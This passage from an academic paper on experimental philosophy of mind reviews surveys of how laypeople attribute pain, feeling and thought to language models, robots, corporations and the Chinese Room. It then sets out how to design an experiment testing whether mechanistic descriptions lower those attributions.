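Language models, the AI systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT, are a useful test case because people can describe them accurately either by their mechanism or by what they do. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of description in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults with little technical knowledge and randomly assigned them to one of three short videos or to no video. The videos had the same narrator, a similar style and the same explanation of how language models learn from large amounts of text.

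The machine video explained that a language model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its example was the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one of the most likely, such as "beach". The tool video covered uses such as summarising and brainstorming, and gave tips for getting better answers. The companion video described empathy and compassion, and claimed that "talking to LLMs is like talking to a close friend". Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including reasoning, feeling happy and being conscious, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

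Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the averages for each group from the same 470 people in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. They sorted the items into three categories from earlier research, called body, heart and mind. Body includes "being conscious", along with joy, fear and hunger. Heart covers social and moral capacities and some emotions, such as pride. Mind covers perception and thinking.

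| Group | All 40 items | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 2.89 | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
| Machine video | 2.80 | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 |
| Tool video | 2.90 | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 |
| Companion video | 3.37 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 |

The companion video raised ratings in every category, and the increase remained when the researchers looked only at the 35 capacities the video had not mentioned. The machine video lowered the overall average by 0.09 points compared with no video, a difference that chance could easily produce. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 0.3 points to a rise of 0.1.

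The comparison between the machine and tool videos tests Adleberg's hypothesis more directly. The videos were similar in length, but one explained how the system works and the other showed what it can do. The tool video also avoids most of the mental language that makes the companion video's results hard to interpret. Ratings were lower after the machine video in all three categories, but only by 0.10 points overall, and chance could easily explain this difference too.

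In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants. They found no evidence that the effects of the videos had changed, although overall ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22. The replication is less useful for studying consciousness because participants rated only ten capacities this time. These included self-awareness, free will and having thoughts, but not "being conscious" or any feeling. The researchers had removed pain from the original list after a small pilot, so it was missing from both studies, and they did not ask participants in either study the question that Adleberg wanted to ask.

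### Did the ratings have room to fall?

A floor effect could hide the influence of the machine video, because ratings that start near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, who regrouped the items for this paper according to which answers went together, emotional capacities averaged only 1.75 on a scale that starts at 1, while cognitive capacities averaged 4.60.

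A floor effect cannot explain why ratings of thinking held steady, because the average in the mind category could have fallen by 3.58 points and the machine video lowered it by only 0.04. If mechanistic descriptions generally made people less willing to attribute mental capacities, this average should have dropped. Adleberg's explanation does not easily account for the result either, since the AGENCY model ties desires and intentions, as well as feelings, to agents. This evidence against it is not decisive, because the mind category includes items such as "remembering things", which people may accept of a computer without seeing it as an agent.

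For consciousness, the floor remains a serious problem. The body category averaged 1.63 without a video, and the lowest possible rating was 1, so it could fall by only 0.63 points. It fell by 0.17, about a quarter of that. The drop could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of nearly 0.4, more than half of what was possible. An average can also hide how few participants are able to lower their ratings. If four in five answer 1 and the rest answer about 4, the average is close to 1.6, but only one in five can go lower. A mechanistic description could persuade many of those few and still hardly change the average.

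Familiarity may also have weakened the video's effect. Only 2 of the 470 participants had never heard of ChatGPT, and most people presumably know that it is a computer program. The group without a video may therefore have already thought of language models as machines, in which case those who watched the machine video learned only what kind of machine they are. People reading about the Chinese Room for the first time have no such settled view, so a description of its parts might affect them more.

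The script may also have had opposing effects. To explain "attention", the technical name for how a model weighs the words it has received, the narrator asks how viewers would complete the sentence about summer. The narrator suggests they might have "paid attention" to the word "favorite", then adds that "Attention in LLMs works similarly." Explaining the mechanism could lower attributions, while comparing it to the viewer's own mind could raise them, leaving little overall effect.

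Inattention is a less likely explanation, because the machine video changed other answers. Compared with people who saw no video, its viewers felt more positive about language models (4.98 versus 4.48) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model whose answers sometimes contradicted themselves. Participants overall agreed with such answers 62% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had seen the machine video, who had evidently learned something from it. Their warmer feelings may even have offset a drop in how much of a mind they attributed to the models, if people attribute more of a mind to things they like.

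### Metaphors and direct claims about AI minds

In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people and varied whether a news story used an anthropomorphic or a computational metaphor for language models. The metaphor also had no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to the models. Participants rated ChatGPT below everything except robots for experience, but above infants, animals and robots for thinking, so ratings of thinking had plenty of room to fall in this study too.

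With two equal groups, a sample of that size would estimate a standardised difference to within about 0.17 either way. Stone's result therefore makes a large effect of metaphor unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. The result also suggests that humanlike wording alone does not explain the companion video's influence. The video made outright claims about empathy and caring, whereas readers can decide how literally to take a metaphor.

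Other researchers have told participants what mental capacities the system has. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 participants. Their texts described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. The autonomy and sentience descriptions both led participants to attribute more mind to the AI, and the sentience description had the larger effect. This is unsurprising, since participants had just read that the AI could feel.

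The autonomy description is more informative because it raised perceived sentience without mentioning feelings, as one would expect if signs of agency incline people to attribute consciousness. But the sentience description raised perceived autonomy by more than the autonomy description raised perceived sentience. Like the analysis by Björnsson and Shepherd, this suggests that people infer feeling from agency and also agency from feeling. Adleberg's argument requires only the first inference. None of the four descriptions explained how the AI works, so the experiments cannot show whether explaining its parts would stop people from making that inference.

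Van Straten and colleagues took the opposite approach with children, telling them that a robot lacks human psychology. This can change what children say about a robot, but like the sentience description, it gives them the answer. A child who then denies that the robot has feelings may simply trust the adult. In a test of mechanistic framing, participants should learn how the system works and draw their own conclusions about its mind.

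### How large an effect to expect

The table gives the results as standardised differences to make them easier to compare. The first two comparisons come from Björnsson and Shepherd and the rest from Chen and colleagues. The values for the videos are approximate because their standard deviations (about 0.76 for the average of all 40 items and 0.86 for the body category) were calculated from the published standard errors.

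| Comparison | What participants rated | Change in points | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic humanoid against indeterministic, three studies | Conscious mental life | −1.63, −1.27, −0.63 | −0.96, −0.76, −0.34 |
| Controllable humanoid against uncontrollable, two studies | Conscious mental life | −0.50, +0.18 | −0.25, +0.11 |
| Machine video against no video | All 40 capacities | −0.09 | −0.12 |
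| Machine video against no video | Body category, including "being conscious" | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Machine video against tool video | All 40 capacities | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Companion video against no video | All 40 capacities | +0.48 | +0.63 |
| Machine video against companion video | All 40 capacities | −0.57 | −0.75 |

Compared with a neutral arm, a mechanistic framing would probably produce a standardised drop of 0 to 0.4, most likely 0.1 to 0.2. The upper limit is roughly the largest drop consistent with the machine video's results. The same range is reasonable for a comparison with a non-mechanistic framing that contains no mental words, since the tool video gave nearly the same result as no video. Chen and colleagues planned their first study to detect a difference of 0.5, so it was large enough to detect the companion video's effect but too small to detect the most plausible effect in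 this setting if Adleberg's hypothesis is right.

Comparing a mechanistic description with a mentalistic one can produce a larger gap. The machine and companion videos differed by about 0.75, of which 0.63 came from the companion video raising attributions. But even this kind of comparison can find no gap when the wording differs only mildly, as Stone's result shows. The determinism texts produced gaps of 0.34 to 0.96, but they gave participants different facts about the humanoid. Researchers who keep the facts the same have no reason to plan for an effect that large.

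These figures come mostly from systems that people had heard of, or could easily picture, before they read the description. For the Chinese Room or the Nation of China, the effect could be larger, because participants have no earlier opinion, or smaller, because they may reject the idea that such a system feels pain whatever they read. A pilot study can at least measure the neutral average.

The choice of question also matters because an average of 40 answers varies less from person to person than a single answer about consciousness. In the third humanoid study, the single answer had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a standardised drop of 0.1 to 0.2 would be only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. If the neutral average were 1.6, as it was for the body category, a drop of that size would take the rating a third to two-thirds of the way to the bottom of the scale.

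## Choosing the systems and the properties to ask about

A mechanistic description can make participants less willing to attribute a property to a system only if some of them would otherwise have done so. Their answers are informative only if they understand the property as the researcher does. Many natural pairings of system and property fail to meet one of these conditions. Few people believe that a corporation feels pain, so a mechanistic description can hardly reduce their number. Many people say that a robot sees red, but they may mean only that its camera detects the colour.

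### Systems with room to fall

A researcher can estimate the risk of a floor effect in advance by subtracting the lowest possible rating from the neutral average. The table does this for five systems that people in earlier studies rated from 1 to 7. The figures for the corporation and the enchanted chair come from Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. Those for the simple robot and the ordinary human come from a later experiment by the same pair, which Wyrwa (2022) summarises in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* The humanoid comes from Björnsson and Shepherd's texts about controllability. Because the questions differed, only large gaps between rows are informative.

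| System | What participants rated | Average | Room to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional corporation | "Is feeling excruciating pain" | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Simple robot | Felt pain | 2.54 | 1.54 |
| Very sophisticated humanoid | Conscious mental life | About 3.5 | About 2.5 |
| Enchanted chair | Can feel happy or sad | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary human | Felt pain | 6.15 | 5.15 |

The best systems to ask about lie in the middle, where participants are unsure or disagree with one another. Ratings of a human have the most room to fall, but people are too sure that humans feel pain for a paragraph to change their minds. Sytsma and Machery compare choosing a system to walking a tightrope. People may deny feelings to a corporation just because it behaves so unlike a human, and they may simply treat a very humanlike system, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, as human.

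One experiment used Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two arms. In the pain version, Jimmy got an electric shock from a red box and did not try to move it again. Participants gave Jimmy an average pain rating of 2.54, compared with 6.15 for a human who did the same. In *You, Robot*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols call it a platitude of our culture that robots can't feel pain or emotion. According to the philosopher Bryce Huebner, people who deny pain to a simple robot tend to say that it is metal, mechanical or not biological. If so, participants in the neutral arm already think about robots mechanistically, and a mechanistic framing adds little. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma mentions a follow-up in which people still tended to deny that Jimmy felt pain when it had a face with changing expressions on a monitor.

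In a 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, people attributed more agency than experience to robots. Reuter explains in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that more than 1,200 people compared two characters at a time. One question was whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. These comparisons rank the characters, but a robot could rank near the bottom because people think it feels nothing or because they think it feels slightly less than a frog. The survey therefore doesn't show how much room there is for a mechanistic description to lower a robot's rating.

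Huebner found more promising systems by mixing bodies and brains. Participants read about David, a human or a robot with either a human brain or a computer processor, and rated on a 5-point scale whether he feels pain. They gave higher ratings to the human with a human brain than to the other three versions, but two of those divided opinion. For the human with a processor, 11 people agreed that he feels pain, 8 disagreed and 6 chose neither. For the robot with a human brain, the counts were 9, 7 and 7. Attributions of belief did not differ reliably among the four versions. Huebner varied the facts about David rather than the framing, but a new study could tell everyone that David has a processor and vary only how much attention the text draws to its workings.

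Two of the five systems in Adleberg's proposal, Leibniz's mill and the Swampman, are poor choices. Leibniz supposes that the mill thinks and feels, which gives participants the answer, and he never describes its behaviour. The Swampman has a human body and hardly any visible mechanism, so participants would probably rate him much like an ordinary man. The Chinese Room, the homunculi-headed robot and the Nation of China are better because each has behaviour to describe from outside and parts to describe from inside, and participants are unlikely to have a settled opinion about them. A pilot study should measure these systems' neutral ratings, and a sensible rule is to keep a system only if at least half of the pilot participants rate its pain above the minimum.

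### How many people think language models are conscious

Surveys give very different impressions of public opinion about language models. According to Comșa's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that most of their American participants would attribute some possibility of phenomenal consciousness to these models. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* adds that attributions were higher among people who knew AI systems better. But far fewer people say yes when asked whether sentient AI already exists. Comșa cites a figure of about 20% of American adults from Anthis and colleagues (2025), and Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports about 17%, almost unchanged from 18% in 2021.

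A survey that asked for probabilities helps to reconcile the majority in one survey with the 17% in another. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience at that time. The median answer was 5%, and the average was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures. Among 582 AI researchers, the median was 1% and the average 12%. A person who puts the chance at 5% attributes "some possibility" of consciousness to AI, but would presumably answer no to a yes-or-no question.

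Ratings of language models therefore have little room to fall in a framing experiment, as the low ratings that Chen and colleagues collected also suggest. The surveys may overstate that room because they asked about AI systems in general, and someone who thinks that some AI system is sentient may still doubt that a particular chatbot is. Opinion also changes over time. According to Sentience Institute, more people saw AI as having feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figure had returned to its earlier level, so a neutral average from 2023 may now be too high.

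Language models are still worth including because they are real systems that participants may use every day. But if the text shows a conversation with the model, both groups must see the same one. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a model's emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking affected judgments more than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue also raised attributions of consciousness for some people and lowered them for others, so a cue can have an effect even if the average doesn't change.

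### Humans, beetles and rocks

Every group should also rate a few familiar things, each described briefly and in the same words for all groups. These calibration items show whether the questions work and how participants use the scale. An adult human should score near the top for feeling pain and a rock at the bottom. Insects should fall in between, since people rate beetles lower than mammals but, as Reuter notes, still attribute some feeling to them.

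If a human scores low, the question is probably flawed. A high score for a rock suggests that participants are joking or not paying attention, although a few may sincerely believe that everything is conscious. All participants read the same description of the beetle. If those who have just read mechanistic descriptions of other systems also rate the beetle lower, the effect has spread beyond those systems, as the suppression explanation predicts.

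### What a corporation can do

In one of the first experiments on how laypeople attribute consciousness, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked about a corporation. Participants rated sentences about the fictional Acme Corp. from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. A sentence saying that Acme was upset about a court ruling scored 5.3, but one saying that it was "feeling upset" scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people must have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, because they are willing to say that a corporation has regrets but not that it feels anything.

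Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the sentences without "feeling" said what the regret was about. They moved that phrase to the sentences with "feeling" and asked 51 students to rate the results. "Acme Corporation is feeling regret about its recent decision" now scored 3.9 and "Acme Corporation regrets" 3.2. The gap for "upset" also reversed, to 3.9 with "feeling" and 3.0 without it. Chance could explain these small reversals, but the large original gap had disappeared. Arico (2010) tested the two changes separately and also found that saying what the emotion was about affected the ratings, while the word "feeling" did not. A study of framing should therefore use the same grammar for all its property phrases and ask whether each statement is true, because a sentence can sound odd and still be true.

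Another problem is that people may deny feelings to a corporation because of what it cannot do. In the same study, "Acme Corporation has insomnia" scored 2.0 and "is getting depressed" scored 1.9. Someone who associates depression with lying awake could reject the second sentence without thinking about consciousness. Knobe and Prinz had also asked about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. People gave it 5.6 for being able to feel happy or sad, against 1.8 for the corporation, so being made of wood evidently didn't stop them from attributing feelings to it. But the chair both behaves like an individual and isn't made up of other people, so either its behaviour or its parts could explain the result.

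Sytsma and Machery demand that researchers compare systems using equivalent descriptions of what they do and how they function. A framing experiment has an advantage here because it can describe the same system, such as the Chinese Room, in two ways. It loses this advantage if the room answers questions fluently in one text and a man only shuffles paper in the other. Even when the texts describe the same behavior, comparing a framing's effects across systems is risky. If a framing lowers ratings of the Nation of China more than ratings of a language model, any of the many differences between the two systems could be the cause.

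### Why pain and happiness

Researchers ask about particular states that everyone has a word for, rather than whether a system is conscious, because few people use "conscious" in the philosopher's sense. Reuter found 21,011 uses of "consciousness" in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 were in academic articles and scientific blogs, and many others meant being awake. In a database of conversations, children and adolescents used "hurt" 4,348 times and a word like "conscious" once. In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz reviewed earlier studies and chose "feeling pain" as the phrase most likely to make people think of experience.

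Participants may take "pain" to mean bodily damage. Reuter and Sytsma (2020) asked people about wounded soldiers who felt no pain until the battle was over, and about 70% said that during the battle such a soldier "has pain but does not feel it". On that understanding, a machine with a damaged part might have pain without experiencing anything. "Feels pain" is therefore safer wording than "has pain" or "is in pain", and the descriptions should not mention damage sensors. At the end of the survey, researchers can ask people who attributed pain whether they meant that the system detects damage, that it hurts, or both.

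Happiness has no obvious location in the body, so participants are less likely to confuse "feels happy" with damage. But several experiments that Reuter reviews suggest that people judge happiness partly by whether a person leads a morally good life. A text that makes the room sound helpful could therefore make it seem happier for that reason alone. People also say "happy to help" without meaning that anyone feels anything, which is another reason to include the word "feels".

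### Did the robot see green?

Philosophers treat seeing a colour and feeling pain as equally standard examples of conscious experience. In the experiment with Jimmy, however, laypeople gave the robot 5.15 out of 7 for seeing red, roughly twice its rating for pain. Philosophers gave it 3.48 for seeing red and 2.02 for pain. Laypeople may have used "see" to mean that the robot could tell the colours apart.

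Fiala, Arico and Nichols told participants that a robot called Jimmy, or an ordinary student called Timmy, had moved a green box, and asked them to tick every statement that seemed right. The list included "saw green" and the alternatives "detected green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people (28%) ticked "saw green" for the robot, against 16 of 28 (57%) for the student. The researchers concluded that people had previously said that the robot saw red because they had no better way to say that it processed the colour.

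Sytsma replied that the result for the student shows that something was wrong with the list. An ordinary human who picks out a green box has obviously seen green, yet 43% of participants did not tick it. Perhaps "saw green" sounded odd beside phrases that mentioned the box. "Detected green" also always came first, so anyone who took the two to mean the same might have ticked only one. Sytsma ran four further studies, changing the target colour to blue:

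- With nearly the same list, 42% of those who read about the robot said that it "saw blue".
- With "saw the blue box" and "detected the blue box", slightly more than half said that it saw the box.
- With "saw" moved to the top of the list, the share rose again.
- With "detected" removed, the majority was too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

These studies are good evidence that the list had lowered the original figure, but weaker evidence about what people meant. A person who ticks "saw the blue box" may mean only that a camera registered it, as when we say that a speed camera saw the car. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) tried to settle this by asking whether the robot "experienced red", and found no reliable difference from the original question. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that even "experiencing red" is less likely than "feeling pain" to make people think of conscious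 experience. While this dispute remains open, a study of mechanistic framing should not use seeing as a measure of consciousness. Its designers can also avoid the list's effect on answers by asking about one property at a time, in random order.

### Do laypeople have the philosopher's concept?

The results for Jimmy support a broader objection, that surveys of laypeople don't measure what Block and Searle were arguing about. Philosophers treated seeing red and feeling pain alike, but laypeople did not. Sytsma and Machery concluded that laypeople lack the philosopher's concept of consciousness, because people who sorted mental states by whether there is something it is like to have them should have treated the two alike.

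Wyrwa replies that two states are too few to support this conclusion. Seeing red and feeling pain have much else in common, since both are automatic and tell us about the physical world. A proper test would cover every type of conscious state, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, as well as mental states that are not conscious. Researchers would then check whether laypeople divide them as philosophers do. None of the sixteen papers Wyrwa examined covered the full range. Reuter adds that people group dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with other conscious states, so they may recognise a colour experience as conscious when they think about dreams rather than boxes.

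Chalmers offers another reply, that people could have a concept of felt pain without having a single concept that covers all experience. If so, researchers can test whether mechanistic descriptions make people less willing to say that a system feels pain, as long as they report the result as a finding about pain.

Sytsma now thinks that laypeople regard pain as something in an injured body part, and deny it to robots because they think a robot's body contains no pain to feel. If so, a mechanistic text could lower ratings of pain by reminding readers that the system is made of paper or metal, without changing what they think about its experiences. A study therefore needs to ask about at least one conscious state that has no location in the body, possibly happiness or imagining.

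### Body, heart and mind

Researchers should also choose properties from more than one of the groups into which people sort mental capacities. Gray, Gray and Wegner had each participant compare many characters on a single capacity. Weisman and colleagues (2017), as Reuter describes, instead had each participant rate one entity, such as a beetle or a robot, on many capacities, including feeling joy, having desires and making choices. Capacities whose ratings rose and fell together formed the body, heart and mind groups that Chen and colleagues later used.

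Malle (2019) found much the same three groups with a larger set of capacities. Seeing belongs with remembering in the mind group, while pain belongs in the body group, which helps to explain why people were much more willing to say that Jimmy sees than that Jimmy feels pain. Averaging over all the capacities would hide such differences, including the difference between pain and thinking, which helps to separate the rival explanations. A study should therefore ask about properties from both the body and mind groups and report them separately. The heart group matters less here, since a system might not feel embarrassed simply because it has no social life.

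### Yes or no, seven points, or a direct question

Adleberg planned to have participants accept or reject each property, which suits a speeded task but loses information about how likely they think each property is. If 17% of participants in the neutral arm say that a system feels pain, a framing could lower that figure by at most 17 percentage points. Yes-or-no answers would also miss a shift from thinking pain unlikely to thinking it almost impossible, because the participant would say no in both cases.

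A 7-point rating can register that change, so it is the better main measure. But as Huebner points out, an average of 3 on a 5-point scale could mean that everyone was undecided or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Wyrwa warns that the steps may not be equal, since moving from 1 to 2 could take a bigger change of mind than moving from 4 to 5. Researchers should therefore publish how many people chose each point. The labels should also make clear that the numbers express how likely the participant thinks it is that the system feels pain, not how intense the pain would be.

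A direct question about experience comes closest to what philosophers mean, but the survey has to explain the idea first. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that a system with subjective experience perceives and feels things from its own point of view, and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. A participant might still think that a camera sees. An explanation can also teach participants the distinction that the survey was meant to check whether they already made. Peressini (2014) drew this objection because the study told participants that humans are "experiencers" and that thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines are not. Those examples would do even more harm in a framing experiment, because they suggest an answer about machines. The direct question should therefore come after all the others, and its examples should not include machines.

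No question format guarantees that an answer expresses a belief. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that several attitudes can lead people to say a chatbot is conscious, and only some of them amount to believing it. One remedy is to ask people who gave high ratings whether they meant them literally.

### Control properties

Control properties let researchers estimate how much of a drop in ratings comes from a general reluctance to say yes. Suppose the average rating for "feels pain" is 3.0 in the neutral arm and 2.4 under the mechanistic framing, while the average for "is more than ten years old" falls from 4.0 to 3.6. General reluctance could then account for 0.4 points of the 0.6-point drop in pain ratings, leaving 0.2 points for an effect specific to pain.

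Controls can have floor effects too. If everyone already says that the Chinese Room cannot walk, a general tendency to say no cannot lower the ratings further. The most sensitive controls are properties that participants are unsure about, because a general reluctance to say yes should affect those answers most. Ideally, their average ratings under the neutral description should be close to those for pain. Some controls should also have obvious answers, some yes and some no, to catch people who give the same answer to everything.

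The control properties should include abilities, such as answering questions, and properties unrelated to ability, such as age and weight. None should concern materials or parts, because a mechanistic description could justifiably change people's answers about those.

### A grid of eight systems and eight properties

The grid below pairs five test systems and three calibration items with four mental properties and four controls, so half of its 64 pairs are controls. "Test" marks the twenty pairs for which the framing might change the answer. The other entries are guesses about answers in the neutral arm, and a pilot should check them.

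| System | Feels pain | Feels happy | Imagines things | Thinks | Answers questions | Moves around | Weighs more than a car | Is more than ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | Test | Test | Test | Test | Yes | No | Unsure | Unsure |
| Homunculi-headed robot | Test | Test | Test | Test | Yes | Yes | No | Unsure |
| Nation of China | Test | Test | Test | Test | Yes | Unsure | Yes | Unsure |
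| Human with a processor for a brain | Test | Test | Test | Test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Language model | Test | Test | Test | Test | Yes | No | Unsure | No |
| Adult human | High | High | High | High | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beetle | Middle | Low | Low | Low | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fist-sized rock | Low | Low | Low | Low | No | No | No | Yes |

The set includes the human with a processor because Huebner's participants were so divided about him. It leaves out an ordinary robot because most people have already made up their minds about robots. Whether five test systems are enough depends on how far the researchers want to generalise. If 64 judgments are too many for one sitting, "imagines things" is the mental property to drop first. "Thinks" should stay, because comparing its ratings with those for pain helps show why attributions fell.

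## Writing two descriptions that differ only in framing

Suppose one group reads that the Chinese Room contains a man who follows a rulebook, while another reads only that the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. People in the second group may imagine a fluent speaker or a powerful computer inside, so the groups' answers may differ because they are judging different systems. If both groups read about the man and the rulebook, they judge the same system, but everyone has been told how it works, and a difference in framing may be too weak to affect their answers. Researchers can usually reduce one of these problems only by making the other worse.

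### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the first problem in general terms. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they lead readers to the same beliefs about every background fact except the one that the researcher means to vary. Let Z stand for the version a person reads, 0 or 1, and B(Z) for the background beliefs that person would hold after reading it. The condition is then:

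**Information equivalence:** B(1) = B(0) for every reader.

Randomly assigning people to descriptions doesn't ensure that the descriptions differ only in framing. It makes the groups similar before they read, but the texts can still leave them with different background beliefs.

In 2015 Dafoe and colleagues gave 3,080 Americans a text about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read that it was a democracy also thought it was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and more likely to be a US ally. In the simplest version of the survey, which gave no information on these points, the groups differed on all ten background beliefs the researchers checked. Most of these inferences were sensible, because real democracies tend to be richer and to have such alliances.

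Readers of a mechanistic description will also infer more than they are told. A rulebook suggests slow replies, gears suggest a machine that always does the same thing, and both suggest that somebody designed the system. Descriptions of AI have similar side effects. Pauketat and colleagues made an AI seem more sentient by describing it as autonomous.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking readers to treat the case as abstract did not help. Stating background facts in both versions, such as the country's alliances and trade, made beliefs about those facts and closely related ones more similar between versions, but beliefs about religion, race and income still differed. Stating more facts can make the problem worse. If both versions placed the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" would be a stronger clue to its religion than it is elsewhere.

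The remedy that worked best was to let chance decide whether the country was a democracy. In the story, the country was a fragile democracy when an army officer shot its president. Either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and the country stayed democratic. Whether the shot was fatal had nothing to do with the country's religion or wealth, so readers had little reason to change their beliefs about either. The method is hard to get exactly right. In a study about childcare at work, a lottery decided who got a free place, but winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the firm, perhaps because winners assumed that it offered more places.

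Both of the remedies that helped can be used in a framing experiment. Researchers can state in every version that the Chinese Room replies within a minute and has never given a nonsensical answer. They can also let chance decide what the reader sees, by having visitors draw tickets for the inside of the room or the counter outside, so that readers can't infer that the author chose the inside view because the parts matter. But the lottery doesn't solve the central problem, because visitors who go inside still learn about the rulebook and those who stay at the counter don't.

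Some studies don't need information equivalence. A researcher can test whether Searle's published description makes people less willing to say that the room feels pain by comparing it with another description, whatever beliefs each one changes. Information equivalence matters for testing Adleberg's stronger claim, that people become less willing because they are thinking about parts and not because they have learned something relevant.

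### Pictures of the inside and the outside

Adleberg proposes giving everyone the same mechanistic text with a picture of either the inside or the outside, which largely avoids giving the groups unequal information. But pictures can introduce other differences, as they did in the experiment closest to this method. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) studied why humanlike robots unnerve people. They recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls and showed each of them a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical components visible, and others saw its humanlike face. Participants then rated its capacity to feel pain and fear from 1 to 5.

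The average rating was 1.30 for the view of the wiring and 1.71 for the view of the face, a standardised difference of about 0.5. Adleberg would predict a gap in this direction, and a change of camera angle was enough to produce it. However, the front view showed a face as well as hiding the wiring, so the face alone could have raised the ratings. There was no third video to separate the two effects. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching and may have influenced the answers.

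Ratings of the robot's capacity to plan and control itself hardly differed between the view from behind, which showed its wiring (2.00), and the view from the front (1.87), so seeing the wiring didn't make the robot seem less capable in general. There is also no sign that it made the robot seem less of an agent, although planning and self-control are more demanding than the minimal agency in the AGENCY model.

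A better experiment would film the robot from the side in four videos, with its face covered or uncovered and its wiring covered or uncovered. For the Chinese Room, both pictures should show the same event, such as one slip of paper going in and another coming out, so that both groups see a conversation. The inside picture also has to show the man, and because he can obviously feel pain, this could raise the ratings. The picture method therefore works better for a machine full of gears than for the Chinese Room or Block's little men.

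### Rewriting sentence by sentence

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide the best example of careful rewriting in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, and wrote two versions of each. One version used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to the AI, and the other avoided it.

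Hou and colleagues changed the articles' verbs, so a model that "thinks about" a problem in one version "processes" it in the other. They also changed who performs the action, so "AI is crafting content" becomes "AI is being used to produce content". They counted wording as non-anthropomorphic only if it neither used human verbs nor presented the AI as the one acting. In making these edits, they tried to preserve the original meaning and keep both versions fluent.

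The researchers recruited participants in the United States between January and May 2026. Each person answered questions about AI, read a packet of three articles (seven or eight pages in all) and answered questions again. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 participants. Of these, 337 had read about language models, 381 had read about recommendation systems, and 97 had read a fifth packet of alarming articles about the dangers of AI.

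The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues calculated 13 outcomes from the answers. For each one, they compared how much opinions changed after the anthropomorphic version with how much they changed after the other version.

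Hou and colleagues judged the results by Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypotheses were that the wording made no difference and that it made a difference, typically of one-eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on a 5-point scale. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no difference means that the data are five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. They treated values above 3 as evidence and smaller ones as inconclusive.

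When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions of the articles on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on 7 outcomes and was inconclusive on 6. For recommendation systems, the counts were 10 and 3. For example, participants' views of AI's effect on society became 0.13 points more positive after they read either version of the language-model articles.

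The alarming packet changed readers' opinions about AI in a single sitting, which shows that the survey could detect such a change. Its readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower afterwards, with a Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The questions on safety testing differed before and after, but that doesn't explain the fall, because readers of the other four packets answered the same questions and became slightly more confident.

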